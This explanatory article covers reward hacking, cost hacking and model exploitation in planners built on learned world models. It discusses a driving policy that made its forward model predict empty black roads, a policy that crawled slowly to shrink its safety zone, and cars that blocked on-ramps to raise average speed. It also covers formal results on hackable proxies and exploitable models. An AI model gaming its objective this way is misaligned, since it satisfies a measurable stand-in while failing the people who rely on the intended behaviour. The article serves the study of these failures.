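# Reward and cost hacking by planners that use learned models

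## Planners that use learned models, and what it means to hack their objective

A planner that uses a learned model picks actions by predicting their consequences with a trained neural network and scoring the predictions. In the April 2020 lecture notes *Prediction and Policy learning Under Uncertainty (PPUU)*, Canziani describes a highway driving policy that learned to make its model predict an entirely black image. A black image contains no lanes and no cars, so its cost is zero. But when the policy drove, it hit other cars or left the road.

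The designers wanted a car that stays in its lane and keeps its distance, but the optimiser worked only on a formula applied to a network's output, and a black screen satisfied that formula. The cost or reward that an optimiser works on is a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. *Reward hacking* means scoring better on the proxy while doing worse on the intended objective. It is called *cost hacking* when the proxy is a cost to minimise. A *planner* is any procedure that picks actions by optimising predicted outcomes. Some planners search again at every step, while others train a policy inside the model beforehand and then run it.

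### States, actions, costs and models

Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) built the highway-driving system behind those notes in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, and most of the vocabulary comes from its parts. The *state* is the information the planner has at one moment. It consists of the car's position and velocity and a small top-down image of the road around the car, with separate colour channels for lane markings, other cars and the car itself. An *action* is a pair of numbers, one for accelerating or braking and one for the change in steering angle. A *policy* is a function from states to actions, now nearly always a neural network.

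The *cost* is a number that the designer assigns to a state, with higher numbers for worse states. Henaff and colleagues penalise coming close to another car and overlapping a lane marking. A *reward* is a cost with the sign reversed. Control engineers tend to minimise costs and reinforcement-learning researchers to maximise rewards, but the choice makes no substantive difference.

A *forward model* is a network trained to predict the next state from the current state and an action. Training is ordinary supervised learning on recorded data, in which an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and recorded next states. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out that training minimises prediction error while the robot is supposed to collect reward, and a small average error does not guarantee a good policy.

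Researchers call a forward model a *world model* when it is rich enough to serve as a simulator. Some world models predict video. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing faulty world models, describes others that compress each observation into a *latent* state, a short list of numbers, and predict only how that list changes. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines world models by their function. Its definition excludes inverse models, which work out the action needed to reach a desired state, and *reward models*, which are trained networks that score behaviour without predicting how the world will change.

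Feed a predicted state back into the model with a new action, and out comes the state after that. Repeating this gives a *rollout*, a sequence of states and actions. The word also covers the sequence that results when a real robot carries the actions out, so it pays to ask which kind of rollout a given score comes from. To score one, a planner adds up its rewards into a *return*:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

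The *discount factor* γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead carries about 35% of the weight of an immediate one, and at γ = 0.99 it carries about 90%. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. A value below 1 also keeps the sum finite when the task never ends, as long as the rewards are bounded.

### Three ways to use the model

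The most direct way to plan with a learned model is to search. The planner proposes many action sequences, runs each through the model, adds up the predicted rewards and keeps the best. It then carries out only the first action, observes where the robot ended up, and searches again. Engineers call this *model-predictive control*. An early deep-learning version, *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017), learned the dynamics, took the reward function as known, and described the method as robust to model errors. Replanning does help, because each search starts from an observed state, but every search uses the same model and so can repeat the same errors.

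Search can require a lot of computation. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) count 9,216 model evaluations per action for the sampling planner they replaced: 512 candidate sequences, six rounds of refinement, three steps ahead. Their planner needs 15 because it starts from five sequences that a policy proposes and improves each one by following the gradient of that sequence's predicted score. For driving, the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes Drive-WM, which generates multi-camera video of several possible futures and selects safer trajectories by scoring the images.

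Henaff and colleagues moved the planning from run time into training. They start from a recorded traffic situation. The policy proposes an action, the forward model predicts the next state, and the policy responds to that prediction, and so on for a fixed number of steps. The cost formula assigns a cost to each predicted state. Because the model, policy and costs are all differentiable, the optimiser can compute gradients, which show how a small change in any of the policy's weights would alter the total cost. It changes those weights to reduce the cost and leaves the model's weights frozen. On the road, the policy acts alone, with no search. The weakness of this method is that the same gradients can also steer the policy towards actions for which the model predicts low-cost images, whatever those images correspond to in the world.

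The remaining option is to treat the model as a replacement for the environment and run ordinary reinforcement learning in it. The planner acts, collects the predicted reward, and makes high-reward actions more likely. No gradient has to pass through the model. Gammelli and colleagues give Dyna-Q, from 1991, as one of the earliest examples. After every real step, it updates its estimates of how good each action is, updates the model, and then updates the estimates several more times using synthetic experience from the model. DreamerV3 goes further. *HanoiWorld* (2026), a paper on a driving controller, describes it as learning a compact latent state and optimising its behaviour through imagined rollouts.

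Learned models are attractive in robotics because physical trials are slow and wear out hardware. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes training that relies largely on imagined rollouts instead. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (2025) lists a similar system for driving, Think2Drive, whose planner works on environment states that a latent model predicts.

In all of these schemes the optimiser determines what the network has to predict, whereas in ordinary machine learning the data set does. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, warns that because planning or policy training queries the model at whatever states the new behaviour leads to, real performance can be substantially worse than the model predicted. Wang and colleagues add that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but still unsafe to optimise against.

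### Randomness and missing data

Predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. For example, the driver in the next lane may or may not pull over, and no amount of footage settles which. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data. If no driver in the recordings ever turned hard into the crash barrier, the network has no examples of this to base a prediction on, but it still outputs one.

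Dense traffic has high aleatoric uncertainty, but a car still has to drive in it. Epistemic uncertainty is the warning sign, because when it is high, a low predicted cost may be baseless. A planner therefore needs to measure epistemic uncertainty separately from aleatoric uncertainty.

The usual way to detect that a model is far from its training data is to measure disagreement between networks. Several networks trained on the same data, called an *ensemble*, agree near the recorded examples, where the data constrain their predictions, and diverge elsewhere. *Dropout* gets a similar effect from a single network by switching off a random subset of its internal units. Each subset, or mask, produces a slightly different network. Henaff and colleagues run the same state and action through several masks, compute the variance of each output across the masks, and sum the variances. They hold fixed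 the random input that represents what other drivers might do, which mostly keeps the randomness of traffic out of the measurement.

An *uncertainty penalty* adds a weighted measure of the networks' disagreement to the cost, which discourages the planner from entering states where they disagree. Spieler and Behnke take a similar approach for simulated robots, using disagreement among networks that estimate future reward. Gammelli and colleagues describe a milder variant that scores each plan under several plausible models and averages the results, so that one model's mistake has less effect. Disagreement is only a proxy for missing knowledge, and it can be low even where knowledge is missing. Henaff and colleagues note that variational inference, the family of approximations that includes their dropout method, can underestimate model uncertainty.

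### Four explanations for bad behaviour

A car or robot controlled by a planner that uses a learned model can misbehave for at least four reasons, which call for different repairs. People tend to call the misbehavior "hacking", often incorrectly.

The simplest problem is *ordinary prediction error*. A forward model with no random input has to make a single prediction even when traffic could develop in many ways, so it averages them, and Henaff and colleagues found that its images grew blurrier the further ahead it predicted. For robots, Wang and colleagues warn of models that generate plausible-looking futures in which the gripper loses contact with the object or the object disappears. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) adds that error can build up over a long plan even when each single-step prediction is accurate. Such errors exist whether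 or not anyone plans with the model, and they make some actions look better than they are and others worse.

*Model exploitation* occurs when an optimiser selects for those errors, so that the planner chooses actions that look good only because the forward model predicts their consequences wrongly. The black-image policy is an example from driving. In robotics, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points to controllers that are optimised in simulation and routinely exploit its discrepancies with real physics. For example, an arm's model might show a cup sliding into the gripper although the fingers have closed a few centimetres short of it. According to the same paper, researchers wrote of "exploiting" a model's uncertain regions well before "model exploitation" became a set phrase, which was only after 2018.

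A robot that acts on its plan visits the overrated state, records what happens there and can retrain its model, so such a mistake tends to correct itself. If the learner has only *offline data*, a fixed set of recordings it cannot add to, the mistake remains.

*Reward hacking through a wrong cost* needs no modelling error. Even if the highway model were perfect, a car standing still in the middle of an empty lane would incur no cost, because the lane and proximity costs that Canziani describes don't penalise a lack of progress. Or suppose a designer rewards a robot arm for keeping its gripper near a cup, hoping that it will pick the cup up. The arm could earn the maximum reward by hovering beside the cup forever. Both examples are invented, but they illustrate a standard point. Gammelli and colleagues warn that reward design is hard and that optimisation can exploit a cost or reward function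 in undesirable ways.

In *poor optimisation of a correct objective*, the model and the cost function are fine, but the planner fails to find the good plan. Gradient ascent on action sequences can get stuck at a local optimum, a plan that no small change improves even though a much better plan exists. Spieler and Behnke start from several candidates for this reason, and they report that earlier gradient-based planners did worse than sampling planners on simulated control tasks. The earlier work attributed this to the gradients without analysing them in detail, so it is not a clear-cut example. A car would have the same fault if its planner sampled a dozen manoeuvres, missed the one that merges into a gap, and stopped on the slip road, even though merging would have had a lower cost under its own cost function.

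Three checks help to tell these apart. The first is to run the chosen plan in the real environment, or in a trustworthy simulator, and score it with the same cost formula. If the score is much worse than the model predicted, the model was wrong about that plan; if the score holds and the behaviour is still bad, the cost is suspect. The second check separates exploitation from ordinary error by testing the model on actions that no optimiser selected. If the model is about right on those but far too optimistic about the chosen plan, the planner has probably exploited it. The third is to give the planner more computing time. A planner that was merely searching badly should improve, whereas one that exploits its model or its cost may get worse, because more search turns up more plans that only look good.

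### Where the proxies enter

A working system usually contains several stand-ins at once, and fixing one of them leaves the others open to the optimiser.

| Proxy | What it stands in for | How a plan can satisfy it without the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | The world's response to an action | The plan leads to states that the model wrongly predicts to be cheap |
| Uncertainty term | Distance from what the training data cover | The plan stays where the networks agree, although they agree on a wrong prediction |
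| Learned simulator | The real environment over many steps | The policy practises a trick that works only because of a fault in the generated world |
| Reward model | A person's judgement of success | The robot produces a view that resembles a finished task and leaves the task undone |
| Hand-written score | Everything the designer cares about | The plan does well on every listed term and neglects whatever the formula omits |

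## Why optimisation finds a model's errors

When a planner picks the plan with the best prediction from many candidates, that plan will on average turn out worse than predicted, even if the predictions have no overall bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decision analysts who rank projects by estimated value, and it applies directly to plans ranked by predicted cost. Suppose that every plan has the same true cost, and that the prediction errors are independent across plans and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. About half the plans then have a predicted cost below their true cost, and the planner nearly always picks one of these because it chooses the lowest prediction.

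The effect grows slowly with the number of plans the planner compares. In Smith and Winkler's table, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), the chosen alternative falls short of its estimate by 0.56σ on average with two alternatives, 0.85σ with three and 1.54σ with ten. The same calculation gives about 2.5σ for 100 plans and 3.2σ for 1,000. A sampling planner with 512 candidates, like the one Spieler and Behnke replaced, would fall short by about 3σ if its errors were independent.

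The result holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed, and Ben-Haim proves this in a few lines. The plan the planner chooses has a true cost at least as high as the truly cheapest plan's, and a predicted cost at least as low. Its gap, meaning true cost minus predicted cost, is therefore at least as large. Which plan is truly cheapest doesn't depend on the predictions, so with an unbiased predictor that plan's average gap is zero. The chosen plan's average gap must then be zero or more.

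Disappointment does no harm if all the plans really cost the same, because the planner loses nothing by choosing one over another. Smith and Winkler also simulated a choice between three alternatives whose true values differ by equal steps, and in 2007 they corrected a simulation error in their original figures. With a spacing of 1σ, the corrected average disappointment is 0.54σ (originally printed as 0.22σ), and the decision maker picks the best alternative 73% of the time. With a spacing of 3σ, the disappointment falls to 0.07σ and the success rate rises to 98%. So the curse does most damage when the prediction errors are about as large as the real differences between plans, or larger.

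Optimisation is less likely to exploit a model's errors when plans share them. If a model adds the same amount to every plan's cost, the ranking doesn't change. Two steering sequences that pass through nearly the same states will also share most of their errors, so a thousand near-copies of one manoeuvre give the planner far fewer than a thousand independent chances to choose a plan because the model underestimates its cost.

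Smith and Winkler propose that the decision maker combine each estimate with a prior expectation, giving less weight to noisier estimates, before picking the best. If the probabilities used are right, the expected disappointment disappears. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply those probabilities. A planner would need probabilities for its model's errors in states that nobody has recorded, where it has the least evidence.

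### Unfamiliar plans and missing corrections

Prediction errors are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose a planner is choosing among 100 plans with the same true cost. Fifty of them stay close to recorded behaviour, and the model's errors there have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other fifty go somewhere unfamiliar, where the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The planner will almost certainly choose an unfamiliar plan, and the predicted cost will be about 2.2 too low. This happens because predictions for unfamiliar plans are more spread out, so the lowest prediction is usually one of theirs, even though the objective doesn't favour those plans.

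*Distribution shift* is a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Often the cause is external, such as a change in the weather or a new camera. In planning, the optimiser itself causes the shift, towards inputs where the model's errors make a plan look better than it is. The shift also compounds within a rollout, because once a predicted state is unlike anything in the training data, the next prediction starts from an unfamiliar input.

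A robot that can act and retrain tends to correct these optimistic errors, but a learner with only offline data cannot. After each correction, the planner moves on to whatever it now overrates most, so the trials tend to remove the most damaging errors first. Pessimistic errors last longer because the planner avoids the places where they would be corrected. If the model wrongly predicts that a good path is blocked, the robot never goes there and never collects the data that would correct the prediction.

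Some exploration algorithms rely on such corrections. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites two, E³ and R-Max, that steer the learner towards uncertain regions because it will either get high reward there or learn something. A learner limited to offline data can't visit those regions, so being drawn to them only does harm. Interaction has risks too, because the trial that corrects a car's model may be a collision.

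### Rewards that rank policies in opposite order

Errors are therefore likely to matter, but a designer might still be able to find a proxy that is wrong yet safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) made this idea precise in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if switching from some policy to another raises the expected return under the proxy but lowers it under the true reward. If the proxy is *unhackable*, increasing the proxy return can never reduce the true return.

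Their main example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values those two rooms at 2 in total.

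A proxy that gives equal reward for all three rooms can also fail. It is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy gives more reward for the attic and bedroom together than for the kitchen alone, even though the kitchen is worth more.

If the robot can act at random, even the proxy that ignored the kitchen can rank behaviours in the wrong order. For example, one robot might always clean just the attic, while another cleans the bedroom and kitchen 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. On average, the first scores 1 under the proxy and the second scores 0.9, but their values to the owner are 1 and 1.8.

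Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. On the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, a proxy can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same return, or the two are *equivalent*, meaning that they rank all policies identically. This is because a policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each state-action pair, weighted by the discounted number of times the policy visits that pair. A reward function therefore acts like a direction in the space of possible visit counts. If two rewards point in different directions, some change in behaviour increases the return under one and decreases it under the other.

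If the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies, however, and the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line, some proxy is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove this by gradually altering the true reward until it reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. At the point just before the reversal, the altered reward ties that pair, and a tie does not count as hacking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* later added the condition on visit counts, which the original proof needs but omits. The condition excludes only degenerate cases.

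### Models that rank policies in opposite order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, from May 2026, holds the reward fixed and studies the same question for dynamics. A *transition model* gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A forward model is a learned approximation to the world's true transition model. The paper calls two transition models *exploitable* if there are policies A and B such that A has a higher return than B under one model and a lower return than B under the other.

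A model passes this test if it ranks policies in the right order, even if it gets every return wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a three-state world, the second model mixes the true dynamics (70%) with random transitions (30%). This distorts the transition probabilities, but the model still correctly ranks a family of policies that differ in a single action probability.

Skalse and colleagues' proof does not transfer to this setting, because return is not a weighted sum of transition probabilities. Changing one probability alters where the robot is at every later step. The new proof uses small changes to a policy's action probabilities. Unless the return in the world and the return in the model increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Making that change and its opposite gives two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. If the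 directions agree throughout a small region, the algebraic form of the return guarantees that all policies rank in the same order in the model as in the world.

It follows (Theorem 1) that if two ways of computing returns rank policies differently and neither is constant, any set of policies containing even a small region (a policy together with all its slight variations) must include a pair that the two rank in opposite order. By Corollary 1, a forward model that fails to reproduce the true ranking must therefore reverse at least one pair of policies, rather than only turning some real differences into ties.

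A sensible optimiser may never consider most of those policies, but Corollary 2 shows that the result still holds under the obvious restrictions. It holds for the set of all policies with fixed action probabilities, for the policies whose return is within any chosen margin of the best, and for policies that are nearly deterministic. The theorem requires only that a set contain a small region, and each of these sets does.

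The paper also shows that every case of model exploitation can be redescribed as reward hacking, because whenever a faulty model puts two policies in the wrong order, some faulty reward would put them in the same wrong order under the real dynamics. Suppose policy A is better than policy B in the real world but worse in the model. The construction keeps the real dynamics and uses a new reward that equals, for each state and action, how much more often B visits it than A does. B beats A under the new reward and A beats B under the original, so the two rewards are hackable. The construction requires knowing which pair of policies the model got wrong, so it can't be used to detect exploitation.

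The converse fails because some reward errors can't be reproduced by any error in a transition model. For example, a machine might have two buttons, with a true reward that counts presses of the left button and a proxy that counts presses of the right. The two rewards rank a policy that always presses left and a policy that always presses right in opposite orders. What happens after a press doesn't affect either policy's return, so no error in the transition model could produce this disagreement. Perfecting the transition model can therefore eliminate exploitation of model errors without improving a bad reward.

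For finite lists of policies, the paper is more pessimistic than its evidence requires. It reports that exploitation persists and that the guarantee that safe proxy rewards exist has no counterpart for models. The counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns the reward at every step, one earns it some of the time, and one never earns it. Every possible transition model ranks the policies in that order, so all models are equivalent. That is the only reason no model is safe without being equivalent, and it also means that nothing in this example can be exploited.

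A finite list of policies can also help if their true returns are far enough apart. If the model's error on any policy's return is at most B, it correctly orders any two policies whose true returns differ by more than 2B. A car choosing among a dozen clearly different manoeuvres may therefore be safe with a model that would be exploitable if the car could choose any steering policy. The paper leaves open exactly which finite lists and tasks allow safe models that aren't equivalent.

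### How far ahead a model can be trusted

Many inversions will be too small to matter. The paper therefore defines a relaxed version in which two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. For the world and a learned model, this means that policy A is better by more than ε in the world and policy B is better by more than ε in the model.

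The size of the disagreement depends on the model's error and on how far ahead the planner looks. The error, δ, is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. The planner's *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor, so it is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the effective horizon is also the largest possible return.

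No pair of policies is ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon is no longer than the *safe horizon*:

H(ε, δ) = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

Suppose δ = 0.001 and the designer can tolerate an inversion of 1 unit of return. The formula gives H = ½(2 + √4000), or about 33 steps, which corresponds to γ of about 0.97. As δ approaches zero, the safe horizon grows without limit. As δ approaches 1, it shrinks to 1 + ε, which allows hardly any planning when ε is small.

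The formula comes from a bound on how wrong a predicted return can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much the real and predicted distributions of states still overlap after each step. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each time, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. With δ = 0.001, that is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. When the reward function is known exactly and h is the effective horizon, the error in any policy's return is at most

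B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

The older version of this bound in effect adds newly misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 100%. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, it allows an error of 990 in a return that cannot exceed 100. Lobel and Parr's bound gives about 91, which is still very large but within the possible range.

B is also the largest inversion that the safe-horizon theorem permits. For everyday use, the paper offers a square-root heuristic: the model is safe if the effective horizon is shorter than √(ε/δ). Turned around, this puts the largest inversion at δ times the square of the horizon. Here are both for a model with δ = 0.001:

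| Discount factor γ | Largest possible return | Largest inversion, tight bound | Largest inversion, square-root heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.0 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the horizon ten times longer and the largest inversion about a hundred times larger. The largest inversion rises from about 0.9% to 9% of the maximum return. The heuristic is close to the tight bound when δ times the horizon is small, but becomes useless as that product grows. At γ = 0.999, the heuristic allows an inversion as large as the entire return.

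A simple case shows that the tight bound cannot be improved in general. A robot earns 1 per step while it stays on a platform and nothing after it falls off, and it can never get back on. One action is safe, and the other carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling each time it is used. The model swaps the two. At γ = 0.99, a planner that trusts the model gets an expected discounted return of about 91, when it could have had 100. The model's predicted chance of falling is wrong by only 0.001 at each step, but the planner repeats the mistake at every step and cannot undo a fall.

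Most cases are milder than this. The paper compares the bound with actual inversions in its three-state world at γ = 0.9, where the maximum return is 10. For one exploitable pair, the largest actual inversion is 0.66 and the bound is 8.79. For another, the figures are 4.35 and 8.52. For the harmless mixture with pure chance, the actual inversion is zero and the bound is 5.58.

The safe horizon is not a safety certificate, for two reasons. First, the definition of ε-exploitation requires both models to disagree by more than ε, so it can miss a case where the learned model rates a policy only slightly above one that is far better in reality. Second, the loss a designer would care about is the amount by which the model's best policy falls short of the truly best one, and Lobel and Parr bound this loss by 2B, which is about 18 out of 100 at γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001.

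The other problem is that δ is a maximum over every state and action, including those absent from the training data, so a low average error on recorded drives is little evidence that δ is small. δ also ignores how far off a prediction is. If a network predicts one definite next position for a car and misses by a millimetre, it has put all its probability in the wrong place, and δ is 1. The formula supports the intuition that model errors call for short rollouts, a defence that a later section examines, but nobody could use it to calculate a safe planning distance for a video model.

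### From a possible inversion to an actual failure

The theorems prove that a wrongly ordered pair of policies exists, but not that an optimiser will reach the worse policy or that the difference will be big enough to notice. The proof of Theorem 1 uses arbitrarily small steps, so the two policies may differ by a negligible amount. Both impossibility results also assume finitely many states and actions, whereas steering angles and camera images vary continuously. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves continuous and partially observed environments to future work.

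Skalse and colleagues acknowledge the first gap, noting that an unhackable proxy guarantees that no hacking will occur, but a hackable one is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts pairs of true and proxy rewards that are no cause for concern. For example, a policy that solves climate change might score well on the true reward and poorly on the proxy, but a robot learning to wash dishes will not find it. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built deliberately flawed proxies for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

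One response is to compare fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls Skalse and colleagues' definition "particularly strict" and applies it to only two policies, the one that is optimal for the proxy and a reference policy. This restriction makes it possible to prove that the paper's proxy is not hackable for that pair. Over all policies, such a proof would be impossible unless the proxy were trivial or ranked every policy correctly.

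*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a *base policy*. It starts from the idea that designers choose a proxy by imagining ordinary behaviour and picking something that tracks the goal under that behaviour. A reward therefore counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy.

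In their traffic example, a few automated cars share a highway with many human drivers, and the goal is to reduce total commuting time. Average speed is a sensible proxy because, in ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved freely and the average went up, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true return fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the base policy's data did not show that average speed and commuting time could both rise when cars did this.

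Unlike the ordering definitions, this one excludes proxies that were never reasonable. Maximising the exact opposite of the true reward leads to a terrible outcome, for example, but no good proxy has been hacked. This definition also concerns the policy that optimisation produces, which makes distribution shift central, whereas the ordering definitions depend on inversions anywhere in the space of policies, including ones that may never matter. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true return that weakens as the new policy's visits move away from the base policy's. They use this bound to justify a penalty on that movement, which a later section discusses with other defences.

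They checked the definition in five environments: the traffic simulator, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a language model trained on human preferences, and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising the proxy without restraint gave a lower true return than the base policy did. These results support the definition as a description of hacking, but they don't show how often hacking happens, because three of the five environments came from Pan and colleagues' collection of known examples.

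Whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on the base policy. A mediocre automated car may count as hacking when compared with a careful driver, but not when compared with a reckless one. Checking the correlation also requires a true reward, which designers usually can't write down. And Laidlaw and colleagues deal with faulty rewards, not faulty dynamics. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests using correlation measures to grade model exploitation too, but does not develop one. A natural version would treat the return predicted by the forward model as the proxy and the recorded drivers as the base policy. By that standard, the black-image policy is a clear failure, because it minimised the predicted cost but drove worse than the people whose trips had trained the model.

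## A highway driving policy that exploited its forward model

The black-image policy came from an attempt to learn to drive in dense traffic entirely from recordings. The US Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) programme had filmed 45 minutes of traffic on Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area from the top of a 30-storey building. The footage covers six lanes and an on-ramp at three times of day, from light traffic to rush-hour congestion. Henaff and colleagues extracted 5,596 car trajectories, about two million steps, and used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

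The researchers inferred each action from the car's path because the rooftop video didn't show the drivers' use of the pedals and steering wheel. The change in speed between frames gives the acceleration, and the sideways change in velocity gives the steering. The policy never drove during training, so the researchers had no data from its crashes to correct the forward model.

### Reading a cost off an image

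The program computes the cost of a predicted state from its top-down image, which covers about 72 metres of road and the width of four lanes. For the proximity cost, it centres a mask on the controlled car. The mask is 1 at the car and fades to 0 at the edge of a safety zone. The program multiplies the mask by the green channel, which shows the other cars, and takes the largest value. A car just ahead gives a cost near 1, and a car outside the zone adds nothing. The lane cost works the same way, with a fixed-size mask and the red channel, which shows the lane markings.

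The safety zone gets longer as the car speeds up. In *utils.py*, a file in the project's public code, it extends for 1.5 seconds of travel plus one metre. That is 31 metres at a speed of 20 metres per second and 16 metres at half that speed. The total cost of a predicted state is

C = C_proximity + 0.2 × C_lane

The weights make avoiding other cars more important than staying between the lines.

Henaff and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict the two costs from a state, and their appendix describes its layers but not its purpose. If the policy learned from this network's output rather than from the formula, the optimiser could have exploited the cost network as well as the forward model.

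The evidence favours the formula. The paper defines the policy's cost as the proximity and lane costs above, and notes that the mask operations are differentiable, so gradients can pass from them through a predicted image. The script that trains the policy, *train_MPUR.py*, loads the cost network only if the user turns on an option that is off by default. *Separating the World and Ego Models for Self-Driving* (Sobal, Canziani and colleagues, 2022), a sequel to the project, calls the 2019 cost "handcrafted". The cost network also ends in a sigmoid, whose output is always above 0, so it couldn't have given a black image a cost of exactly zero. This last point is weak evidence, because a lecturer might well round a tiny number down.

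The public code, which Canziani hosts in the repository *pytorch-PPUU*, is not an exact record of the 2019 experiments. It last changed in October 2022. Its default weight for the uncertainty penalty is 0.05, compared with 0.5 in the paper, and its training script includes a cost for leaving the road that the paper's formula lacks. The repository's notes also offer the cost network for download to anyone who wants to train a policy. So someone may have trained policies on the learned cost, but the published policies almost certainly used the formula.

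### How an action reaches the cost

The forward model takes as input the last 20 states, an action and a *latent variable* z. This variable is a short list of random numbers that represents whatever the past states and the action don't determine, such as whether another driver brakes. The deterministic version has no z, which is why its images blur.

During training, a second network, the posterior network, looks at the true next state and proposes a z that would help to predict it. The training loss for one step is

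‖s′ − f(s, a, z)‖² + β × KL(q ‖ p)

The recorded next state is s′, and the model's prediction of it is f(s, a, z). The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior network's distribution q is from a fixed bell-shaped distribution p, called the prior. This term discourages the posterior network from passing on too much information about s′. The next state isn't available during planning, so the program draws z from the prior, and different draws produce different traffic.

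During policy training, the gradient of the cost passes back through the pixels of the predicted image and the forward model to the action, and then to the policy's weights. This lets a policy that brakes too late learn from a predicted collision several steps ahead.

The same method can search over traffic as well as actions. Canziani points out that gradient ascent on the latent variables finds futures in which the other cars drive into you. If a planner could choose these variables to lower its own cost, the predicted traffic would presumably always make way, so it matters that the program draws them at random.

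### Predicting an empty road

If the formula supplied the cost, the policy exploited only the forward model, which wrongly predicted an all-black image that the formula then scored correctly.

The policy outputs two numbers per step, which affect the pixels only indirectly, through the model's predictions. Each predicted image becomes part of the input for later predictions, and the steps are a tenth of a second apart. After two seconds, all the model's input images are its own predictions, so an unusual sequence of accelerations and turns can take the predictions far from anything in the recordings. The gradients then push the policy towards predictions with the fewest bright pixels under the masks.

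Canziani's lecture notes describe the black images, and the 2019 paper reports the policy's results. The unpenalised policy had a low average predicted cost, 0.05, but never reached the end of the test road. Since the predicted cost was not zero, perhaps not every frame went fully black.

### Slowing down to shrink the safety zone

Another shortcut, slowing down, needed no error in the forward model, because the safety zone is shorter at lower speeds. If another car is 16 metres ahead, then at 20 metres per second the safety zone extends 31 metres, and the mask has a value of about 0.5 where the other car is. At 10 metres per second with the same gap, the zone ends at 16 metres and the cost is zero.

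Henaff and colleagues found that a policy could learn to slow down excessively, then try to speed up only when another car got close. The safety zone sensibly lengthened with speed, since a fast car needs more room to stop, but with no term for progress, driving very slowly gave the lowest cost. A perfect forward model would have predicted the same low cost, so this is cost hacking rather than model exploitation.

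They stopped it by *detaching* a gradient, which means treating a quantity as a constant when computing how to change the policy. The predicted speed still set the length of the safety zone, but the gradient no longer included the benefit of shortening the zone. The policy could still learn to brake to open a gap, because the gap appears in the image.

This repair works because the optimiser follows gradients. It leaves the cost formula unchanged, so a planner that samples whole action sequences and compares their total costs would still compute a low cost for crawling.

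### A latent variable that did the steering

The forward model also had a fault that did not come from planning. When a driver steers slightly left, everything else in a car-centred image swings to the right, and a model that fails to predict this makes a large error across many pixels. The posterior network receives the next image during training, so it can encode the swing in z. The forward model can then predict the turn accurately without using the steering action. Canziani calls this an information leak.

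Henaff and colleagues demonstrate the leak on their project page by combining latent variables from one drive with actions from another. The car in the predicted video turns as it did in the drive that supplied the latent variables. A policy trained in such a model gets poor information about the effects of its own steering.

The remedy is *latent dropout*, which the paper calls z-dropout. On a random fraction of training steps, the program ignores the posterior network and draws z from the prior. This z carries no information about the next image, so the model can predict the turn only from the action. The default model in *utils.py* does this half the time.

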